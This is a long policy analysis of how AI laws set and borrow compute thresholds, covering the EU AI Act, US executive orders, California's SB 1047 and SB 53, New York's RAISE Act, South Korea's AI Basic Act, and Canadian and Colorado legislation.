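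Leaving the threshold unchanged has not made the law very predictable either. Companies have known since 2025 that the threshold might change, but not when or by how much. A published date for each review would let them plan and force the Commission to decide.

Until then, developers can use the rebuttal procedure to get unremarkable models exempted from the stricter rules. If the Commission applies its own definition, most models just above 10^25 should now qualify, because they no longer match the most advanced ones. But the procedure is meant for exceptions, and the AI Office has to assess each case, which would be much harder with a hundred cases a year than with ten.

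The delay has probably done little harm so far, since the most powerful models are well above any threshold under discussion. Capable models below the threshold are a greater concern, and raising it would exclude more of them. If the Commission does raise the threshold, it should also say how it will find and designate those models.

A jurisdiction that copies Article 51 copies both the 10^25 training-compute threshold and the power to change it, but it also needs officials who can judge when a change is due. The Commission has more such officials than almost any other regulator and still hasn't changed the threshold. If it does, a jurisdiction that copied the number will stay at 10^25 until it updates its own rules. A small country could instead apply its rules to whichever models are on the EU's list of systemic-risk models. It then wouldn't have to choose a threshold or evaluate models,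 but the Commission would have to publish the list first.

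## The 10^26 threshold in United States rules

In October 2023, a few weeks before EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, a US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 as a stopgap. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but the number is now in California and New York law, where only the state legislatures can change it.

### A temporary figure

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team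 tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

A company can't tell whether a model meets that definition before training it. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone design a pathogen.

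Owners of computing clusters had to report them if they could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. This fits the main figure fairly well:

time to reach the threshold = 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

At 40% of its theoretical speed, which is more realistic, such a cluster would need about a month.

Unlike the formula for computer exports, the order counted all operations equally, however long the numbers involved.

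No model on sale at the time was known to reach the threshold, so the order was aimed at models companies were still planning.

Caputo notes that the Commerce Department was supposed to replace these figures with its own. On 15 January 2025, the department used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Rule. President Trump rescinded the executive order five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, before the department had finished replacing the figures.

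### SB 1047 and the objection to size

California's legislature had already borrowed the figure for SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release and held them liable for severe harm. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that took 10^26 FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million, as well as modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million.

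The cost test would have changed the threshold over time, because a fixed sum buys more computation each year. A model had to pass both tests, so:

limit = the higher of 10^26 FLOP and the compute that $100 million buys

Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $200 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $90 million in 2026, and a new model trained with that much compute would fall outside the law. This adjustment, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, could only relax the threshold.

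The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the bill's definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations, but the legislature would not have had to vote again.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. The Hill quotes his warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

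His point about small models is sound. SB 1047 had dropped the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data, the one provision aimed at small models. But looking at where a system is used would not have solved the problem, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous whatever use its developer sells it for.

Newsom also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the governor's call for safety protocols hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required companies spending $100 million on a model to publish safety protocols and follow them. The vetoed bill's updating clause was stronger than anything in the state laws that followed.

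### SB 53 and its yearly review

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same measure of size he had objected to in 2024.

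SB 53 requires much less of developers, which may explain the change of position. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it sets no specific safety standards. Companies must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A badly placed threshold does less harm when developers must publish a document than when they must pass a test before release.

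The law replaces the cost test with a revenue test. All developers of frontier models must publish a basic report on each model. Only "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. These duties began on 1 January 2026, when the 10^26 figure was 26 months old.

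California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether and how to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve" because officials must review these definitions every year as more models cross the threshold. The review is weaker than that description suggests, since it does not require the legislature to change anything.

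The first review is due by 1 January 2027. If legislators acted on it during 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, when the figure would be more than four years old.

The department's instructions also favour raising the threshold. The department must make sure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which moves up as training runs grow. The instructions don't require it to look for dangerous models below the threshold. Yet the law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the legislature might then need to pass another law.

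### How New York's text became California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The act's threshold required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original text also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that companies counted as large developers once they had spent a total of $100 million training frontier models.

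Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the spending tests with California's $500 million revenue test and moved the act's effective date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027.

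Revenue shows how well a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A startup that raises billions of dollars, spends $300 million on a training run and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the first text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Under the amended Act, it only has to publish a basic report on each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from large frontier developers, so the startup would not face them.

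The amendments also removed the clause on distilled models, which was New York's only way of covering capable models trained with relatively little computation. The state removed it to match California's law, which never had such a clause. The amended text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, as California's does.

| Text | Figure | Extra conditions | Who may change the figure | Duties began | Age of the figure |
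|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce | January 2024 | 3 months |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost of $100 million | State agency, with a board's approval | Never (vetoed) | – |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 26 months |
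| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 38 months |

One part of New York's law can follow changes made elsewhere. The state's AI office may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, and must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule no longer qualifies. The office can also write regulations to implement the act and ask developers for more information. But the act sets the 10^26 figure and does not let the office replace it.

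### Registration begins

Unlike California's act, this one requires large frontier developers to register with the state. They must name their main owners and contacts, renew the registration every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to register can cost $1,000 a day.

New York announced in September 2026 that registration would start in November, as *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported. The portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

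Illinois joined California and New York on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in 2027. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the act as modelled on those states' bills. The federal government also returned to the subject with Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require licences.

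### Which models are above the line

Epoch AI's estimates put Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 above 10^26. The leading American companies' newest models very probably exceed it too, given how fast training runs have grown.

It is harder to tell whether models close to the threshold exceed it. Given the usual error in Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores, a model it puts at 1.5 × 10^26 operations could easily have taken anything from 7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 to train. An error of that size would still leave Grok 4 above the threshold.

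The best-known developers outside the United States and China seem to fall below SB 53's threshold. Estimates available in July 2026 put both France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere under it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer.

New York must publish a list of the companies that register with the state, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will register. The list will show which companies accept that they have crossed both the compute and revenue thresholds, but not which of their models crossed the compute threshold or by how much.

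Some companies will be unsure whether they count as frontier developers. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^22 FLOP of its own training. The result is a frontier model because the original training run counts toward the 10^26 threshold. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet that threshold when training the model, so the firm probably has no duties under the act.

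### Why the number outlived the order

The best-documented reason is that states wanted their rules to match. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The amendments support her claim. They added California's revenue test, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

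California probably chose 10^26 because it lacked a better measure. Consistency with other states doesn't explain the choice, since no other state had such a law. The executive order had defined dangerous models by their abilities but still needed a number that companies could check in advance. In his veto, Newsom asked for a rule based on actual risk, but a year later legislators had no agreed test of risk to replace the compute threshold. Training compute tracks ability less well than it did in 2023, but a developer can still calculate it before training begins.

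Industry pressure is a weaker explanation for the number itself. Andrews reports that technology companies pushed for the changes to New York's act, but those changes kept the 10^26 threshold while altering nearly all the provisions around it. The companies had little reason to oppose the threshold, because it covers so few of them and, as New York's legislators noted, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered more companies and probably met more opposition.

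The threshold also lasted because it was set high. In 2023 it was nearly five times the compute used to train the largest model on sale. When California and New York were writing their laws, it separated the newest models from the rest reasonably well, while the EU's lower threshold had already drawn complaints. It is now about a fifth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Changing either law is harder now that the two match. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, New York's would stay at 10^26 until its legislature acted, and companies would again face two definitions. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the other. Unlike the Wassenaar countries, the two states have no shared process for agreeing on a new figure. Each will get recommendations from its own agency, and neither law requires the agencies to consult each other.

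## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, borrows from the EU, Canada and California. Scholars have documented its history better than that of almost any other copied AI law. Unlike California and New York, South Korea put its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an enforcement decree, a government regulation that fills in the details of a statute, so the government can replace the threshold without a vote in the National Assembly.

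The fullest account is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Sangchul Park is a law professor at Seoul National University who took part in many of the events he describes. In 2021 he advised the Ministry of Science and ICT, which was preparing the law, not to copy the EU. He now serves on the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, which has told the ministry to get the Act amended. He also chaired the academic group whose draft became the prototype for that instruction. The ministry he criticises helped fund his research. His account is detailed and cites official documents throughout, but he thought the EU model was wrong for Korea before Korea adopted it.

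### From the first bills to the decree

Legislators introduced several AI bills in the parliamentary term that began in 2020. One of them, dated 1 July 2021, came ten weeks after the European Commission published its proposed AI Act. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed its declaration that the government should allow AI first and regulate it later. The bill lapsed when the term ended in 2024.

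In the next term, the science committee merged nineteen bills into one on 26 November 2024 and left out the disputed declaration. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December. The ministry published a draft decree in September 2025 and issued the final version on 21 January 2026, one day before companies had to comply with it. The guidelines explaining the decree came out on the day the Act took effect.

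Korea drew on several jurisdictions for the law. The horizontal structure, in which one law applies the same duties to AI in every industry, came from the EU. The term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill and replaced "high-risk AI" late in the drafting. California's vetoed SB 1047 partly inspired the duties for the most powerful systems, and the decree uses the same compute figure as that bill.

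| What Korea borrowed | Where it came from | Age on 22 January 2026 | Status of the source that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal structure | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 57 months | High-risk duties not yet in force |
| The term "high-impact AI" | Canada's bill, June 2022 | 43 months | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Duties above 10^26 FLOP | SB 1047, with a figure from an executive order of October 2023 | 27 months | Bill vetoed, order rescinded |

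Korea therefore missed the main benefit of copying late. Its legislators could read the EU's final text, but nobody had yet enforced the parts they borrowed. The Canadian bill lapsed eleven days after the National Assembly passed the Korean one. The EU's duties for the uses listed in Annex III start in December 2027, more than 22 months after Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect. The ministry says it will revise its guideline on assessing an AI system's impact on people's rights once the EU publishes its own template. Park asks why Korea rushed to apply an unfinished law.

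Korea left out the EU's bans on certain practices and the lighter duties the EU places on all general-purpose models. It also merged the EU's separate categories of company into one, the "AI business operator", which later caused much of the trouble.

### Why the ministry followed the EU

Britain and Japan have mostly left AI to the regulators of each industry. Park argues that Korea's science ministry preferred a single law covering all industries because it would give the ministry authority over a technology that other ministries also wanted to regulate. Park calls this decision "bureaucratic rent-seeking". The part of the ministry responsible for AI descends from a telecommunications regulator that began as a postal agency and gradually extended its rules to internet providers and online platforms.

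Park also gives the ministry a more sympathetic motive. The Korean public and media tend to blame the government after an accident if no law punishes those responsible, so officials were under pressure to pass something quickly. To get the votes, they combined support for the AI industry with regulation in a single bill. Officials have hinted to him that they mainly wanted the industrial support, and accepted the regulation to win over civil society groups and progressive legislators who favoured European safeguards.

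The need for votes explains more of this history than the desire for power does. The ministry tried for years to keep the declaration about allowing AI first, and after the law passed, it used the decree and guidelines to narrow the law. A ministry that mainly wanted more authority is unlikely to have done either.

Park's explanation of the drafting errors is more convincing. The National Assembly's science committee also oversees broadcasting, one of the most contested subjects in Korean politics, so parties choose members who can fight over it. Eleven of the committee's twenty members were former journalists, and three had a background in science or technology. The committee produced two overlapping paragraphs on labelling AI-generated content, apparently by mistake.

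Korea also had commercial reasons to keep its version lighter than the EU's. It has large domestic technology companies, such as Naver, which had about 63% of the Korean search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%. American companies lobbied too, and the government had to consider its trade relations with the United States.

### How the guidelines changed whom the Act protects

After the Act passed, complaints grew that it would burden every industry that used AI. The ministry chose to narrow the Act by interpreting its terms rather than ask the National Assembly to amend it.

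The Act covers "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop and provide AI and companies that provide products or services using AI that someone else developed. Lawyers had taken the second group to include employers, hospitals and banks that use AI in their work, organizations the EU calls deployers. The ministry's guideline emphasizes the word "provide". Under the guideline, an employer that screens job applicants with AI is not an AI business operator, because it does not provide AI to anyone. It is a "user", which the Act defines as someone who receives AI products or services, and most of the Act's duties exist to protect users.

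Park illustrates the result with hiring software:

| Who | Under the EU AI Act | Under the Korean guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the software | Has the full high-risk duties | Has the high-impact duties |
| Startup that resells it | Has light duties | Has high-impact duties |
| Employer that uses it | Has duties | Protected |
| Job applicant | Protected | Mostly not protected |

Park compares AI rules with environmental laws, which protect everyone pollution might harm, not only the polluter's customers. The Korean guidelines require a small reseller to protect an employer that may be far larger and could simply negotiate a contract. The reseller is also supposed to assess the software's impact on people's fundamental rights, although only the employer knows how it will use the software. The guidelines recommend considering job applicants as well, but Park finds no basis for this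 in most of the Act.

The guidelines do not bind judges, so a court could reject the ministry's reading. Park thinks the Act's wording fits deployers better. If the courts agreed with him, thousands of employers and banks could be classed as AI business operators, including for the period before the ruling.

Companies disagree about what the guidelines mean for AI they use internally. In his column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains that a company that connects an outside language model to its online shop's customer service chatbot is clearly an operator, while one whose staff merely summarise documents with AI is not. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, requested 19 changes to the Act. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that businesses complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI for customers.

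Less than three weeks later, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned of the opposite problem at a seminar, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. A lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI. If that argument held, the lender would have no duty under the Act to tell applicants about the AI, and applicants who don't know about it can hardly challenge its decisions. Kang said the law should rule this argument out, but did not say it was correct.

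The ministry's reinterpretation worked better for labelling. The Act requires companies to tell users when AI generated a piece of content, but a user who asked for a picture already knows that, and fake pictures usually deceive other people. The decree and its guideline therefore allow a simple logo or line of text while the content stays inside the AI service, but require a mark in the content itself once someone downloads or shares it. Realistic deepfakes need a mark that people can recognise. These rules protect third parties better than the Act's wording does, though anyone can crop out a visible logo, and the Act doesn't apply to the ordinary users who make most deepfakes.

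Companies still find the labelling rules confusing. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

### High-impact AI with almost nobody using it

The Act lists ten areas in which AI can be high-impact, including energy, medical devices, hiring, loans, policing, transport and schools. Companies must manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. The list resembles the EU's, but the guidelines narrow it considerably. Hiring software, for example, counts only if it is fully automated. The decree also exempts self-driving cars, nuclear facilities and some medical products from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

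When the Act took effect, the government said that no service in Korea was high-impact (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials expected fully self-driving cars to qualify in future.

More systems may fall into this category without any change to the rule, as companies let AI agents handle whole tasks that employees used to check. A company could still avoid the category by having an employee approve each decision, however briefly. South Africa's rule on automated decisions, copied from a 1995 European text, has the same weakness. Kang noted that when an employee reads an AI's score before deciding on a loan, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the decision, and the criteria for this are unclear.

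The guidelines also don't settle whether general-purpose models are exempt from the high-impact duties. Researchers raised much the same problem with the EU's draft in August 2021, and EU negotiators spent more than two years solving it. Korea passed its Act a year after they finished, but left unclear what a model's developer is responsible for when another company adapts the model for hiring or medicine. Under the guidelines, developers should give information and training to the companies that provide their AI to others, but a developer can hardly do this if anyone can download its open-weight model.

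### The threshold that caught no model

Article 32 of the Act deals with the most powerful systems. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the minister. The Act leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which added two further conditions. A system has these duties only if all of the following are true:

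- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Jie reported that in January 2026 the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met these conditions. Officials still presented the duties as a world first, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since 1 January 2026.

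The compute condition alone doesn't easily explain why the government found no such model. No Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP, but Park cites Epoch AI estimates of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He calls such figures speculative, but the Grok 4 estimate would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. Grok 4 was also one of the most advanced models of 2025, so it presumably used state-of-the-art technology. The government probably thought that no existing model posed a broad and serious enough risk.

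The government does not appear to have announced a covered model since then. In mid-November, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) described the three conditions as current law and named no model that met them. A developer may have accepted the duties privately, since Article 32 requires reports to the minister but does not require a public list.

Crossing the EU's compute threshold is normally enough to trigger the extra duties, and the Commission can also designate models below it. In Korea, high compute is only one of three requirements, and Article 32 does not let the minister designate models below the threshold. A distilled model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be exempt even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

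The requirement for state-of-the-art technology partly keeps pace with AI, because older models should stop meeting it as better ones appear, without officials having to raise a numerical threshold. This could spare Korea the EU's problem of a growing number of unremarkable models above the threshold. But like the automatic clauses in American rules, the requirement can only relax the threshold.

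Park wants the government to reconsider the 10^26 threshold, partly because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computation it uses while answering. The government can change the threshold relatively easily because it is set in the decree. Lowering it would make no difference, however, if officials don't think even models well above the current threshold are dangerous enough to qualify. They would first have to explain what counts as a broad and serious risk and how a developer should test for it. A company that is unsure whether its system counts as high-impact AI can ask the minister to decide, but Article 32 has no equivalent procedure.

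### Penalties and amendments

The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would advise companies and impose no fines. It also suspended investigations, except, according to Park, in serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The ministry could impose fines no earlier than late January 2027, when the 10^26 figure will be almost 39 months old.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,300. New York's maximum for a first violation is about fifty times as much. Jie reports that the Korean ministry will impose a fine only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation. A company that can afford to train a leading model would barely notice the fine and would have more to fear from the ministry's power to order it to suspend an activity.

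Legislators began amending the Act before it took effect, with an amendment dated 20 January 2026. Changes covering government purchases of AI and support for people who have difficulty using it took effect on 21 July, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In October, 이 reported on another amendment, which requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data (*과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). These changes mainly help the AI industry and the public sector, and do not address the problems Park describes.

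Bills on the regulatory parts were at an early stage in August 2026. Legislators had introduced nine amendment bills in about six weeks, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. By 7 August, seven had gone to the science committee and two were still open for public comment. Two of the nine deal with recent developments in AI:

- Kim Sung-won's bill of 3 August would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. His office argued that the Act covers high-impact AI only in general terms and does too little about high-risk models and cyber threats.
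- Kim Hyun's bill of 25 June would make companies define an AI agent's permissions in advance, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

The first bill could fill the gap in Article 32 by letting officials regulate dangerous models below the compute threshold. They would still need to find those models, which has been difficult even for the better-staffed EU. The second bill would regulate the company that connects an agent to email or bank accounts, whereas the EU regulates agents mainly through the models behind them.

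Limits on permissions would not settle who pays when an agent causes harm. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at the November seminar that the Act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators or to compensate victims. He also said that a person who checks an agent's work afterwards may be too late to prevent harm, but an agent that needs approval for every step saves little work. He suggested separating the actions that need approval in advance from those an agent can take alone.

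Other bills would exempt minor AI editing from the labelling rules, or expand the high-impact list to include software that assigns work and manages staff. One bill, by Ahn Cheol-soo, would require developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and companies that offer the service to the public to add visible ones. Korea dropped the distinction between types of company when it simplified the EU's model, and this bill would partly restore it, at least for labelling.

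### Passing first and amending later

The Act's defenders presented it as a starting point. In December 2024, the chairman of the committee that gave the bill its final legal review said the Assembly should pass it and fix any gaps by amendment. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January 2026 that it "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

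This is a reasonable way to deal with a changing technology, and Korea limited the harm from mistakes by setting low fines and a grace period. The EU's experience partly supports the opposite approach, since slow negotiations gave legislators time to add duties for general-purpose models. But the EU's law is now harder to change. A country that expects to amend its law often may do better with a short statute and a detailed decree.

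The approach depends on legislators returning to the difficult parts. The presidential council has instructed the ministry to propose changing the protected group from "users" to "affected persons", dividing duties more clearly between companies, and improving the labelling rules. The ministry has set up a task force, but Park is unsure how much of this will end up in the ministry's bill. In November 2026 the council also decided that the government should normally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that legislators had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The Assembly therefore has plenty of proposals, and making them consistent with each other will be harder than finding them.

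Meanwhile, companies must prepare for duties that may soon change, and job applicants lack protection that the council thinks they should have. In April 2025, Hwang Jeonga, one of the few former scientists on the science committee, proposed a bill to postpone enforcement for three years, but it did not win enough support. A shorter delay might have been a better compromise, because it would have given companies more than a day with the final decree before enforcement.

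### Park's advice to other countries

Park draws three lessons for countries that want a lighter version of the EU's law. They should keep the roles of developers, distributors and deployers legally distinct and give each duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They should rely on international technical standards to stay flexible, but make clear who must protect whom. They should also separate the rules on AI systems, which ought to protect everyone affected, from consumer rules on AI products and services.

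The advice on roles has the best support, and a country can follow it whether or not it shares Park's dislike of horizontal laws. Korea removed distinctions that looked like European red tape, and its ministry had to use guidelines to decide whether an employer was a regulated company or a protected customer. A country that wants fewer rules can exempt small deployers or reduce their duties without putting them in the same legal category as other companies.

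Relying on standards is a good idea once they exist. European standards bodies were still writing standards for high-risk AI when Park's article appeared, so a country that followed his advice then would have had to wait for them or write its own. Standards can also go out of date, but experts can revise them without going back to the legislature.

Park's distinction between systems and services is harder to apply to an assistant that one company develops, sells to the public and updates every few weeks. The company's customers need consumer protection, and the people whose job applications the assistant sorts need protection from its mistakes. A country can give the two groups separate rights but will often have to enforce both against the same company.

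## Canada, Colorado, Brazil and a survey of twenty jurisdictions

Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that never passed. Canada, Colorado and Brazil all started with rules for particular uses of AI and then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models. Canada's government tried to add rules for these models to a bill already before parliament. Colorado's legislators removed the provisions on them and passed the rest of their bill. Brazil's Senate wrote a new section on them, but the lower house has yet to approve it. As of early December 2026, none of these texts is legally binding.

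### Canada's unfinished bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a bill that would also have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses. Like the EU's proposal of the year before, most of its duties covered a class of risky systems, but it didn't list those systems. The government would decide later, by regulation, which systems were "high-impact". Companies responsible for those systems would have to reduce the risk of harm and biased results, monitor the systems, describe them publicly in plain language and tell the minister about serious harm.

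Because the bill left the category undefined, it couldn't go out of date, and officials could have defined it to suit the systems of 2025. But members of parliament had to consider the bill without knowing which companies it would cover. The bill also had no special rules for models that thousands of other companies might build on.

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, tried to fix both problems after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 he sent the committee studying the bill a set of amendments. They listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care, policing and the moderation of online content, and let the government change the list by regulation. They also defined a general-purpose system as one designed for many fields and purposes, including some its developers had not foreseen. The developer of such a system would have to assess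 and reduce risks before release, test the system, and try to make any text, images or sound it generated identifiable as AI output.

This definition had no threshold, so a small company offering a versatile chatbot could have had much the same duties as OpenAI. EU negotiators agreed on separate duties for the most capable models less than two weeks after Champagne sent his amendments. Canada could still have adopted the EU's solution because its bill was in committee, but the committee never voted on the AI part. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed.

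Korea did not borrow the amendments on general-purpose systems, although they had been public for a year when its National Assembly voted.

Canada has since concentrated on building expertise, and in its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", it promises to expand the national AI safety institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a law covering all industries was unlikely because the government's priority was to commercialise AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

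### Colorado's two acts

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The term "high-risk" and the distinction between companies that develop AI and those that deploy it came from the EU. Most of the wording came from a Connecticut bill, which failed that same month after Connecticut's governor threatened to veto it.

The bill that Colorado legislators introduced in April 2024 included duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training content. These were almost exactly the duties that EU negotiators had agreed for all such models four months earlier. The bill was one of the fastest attempts anywhere to copy the EU duties, but legislators removed that part within weeks.

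The version they passed covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a person's job, loan or home. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They first postponed it from February to June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April 2026 and that enforcement was suspended. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) records that the state repealed the act on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

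The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people. SUN MEDIA's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見* (2026) describes its main duties. Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, its known limits and the kinds of data they trained it on. Deployers must notify people before using it for a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review".

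PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the new act narrower than the old one but still significant for the companies it covers. Both descriptions seem fair, and the change should help the rule last, because a duty to explain why a landlord rejected a tenant works whether the landlord used a simple scoring formula, a language model or whatever replaces it.

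It is hard to decide how much the technology must contribute to a decision before the act applies. The 2024 test was whether the technology was a "substantial factor" in the decision, while the 2026 test is whether it "materially influences" the decision, for example by ranking or scoring people. In August the attorney general proposed draft rules with both a lower and a higher threshold, and he held a hearing in October. If he chooses the lower one, the act will cover more decisions as employers come to rely on AI rankings, even if no one amends it. The higher one would make it easier for a company to say that its staff made the decision, as companies can also do under South African and Korean law.

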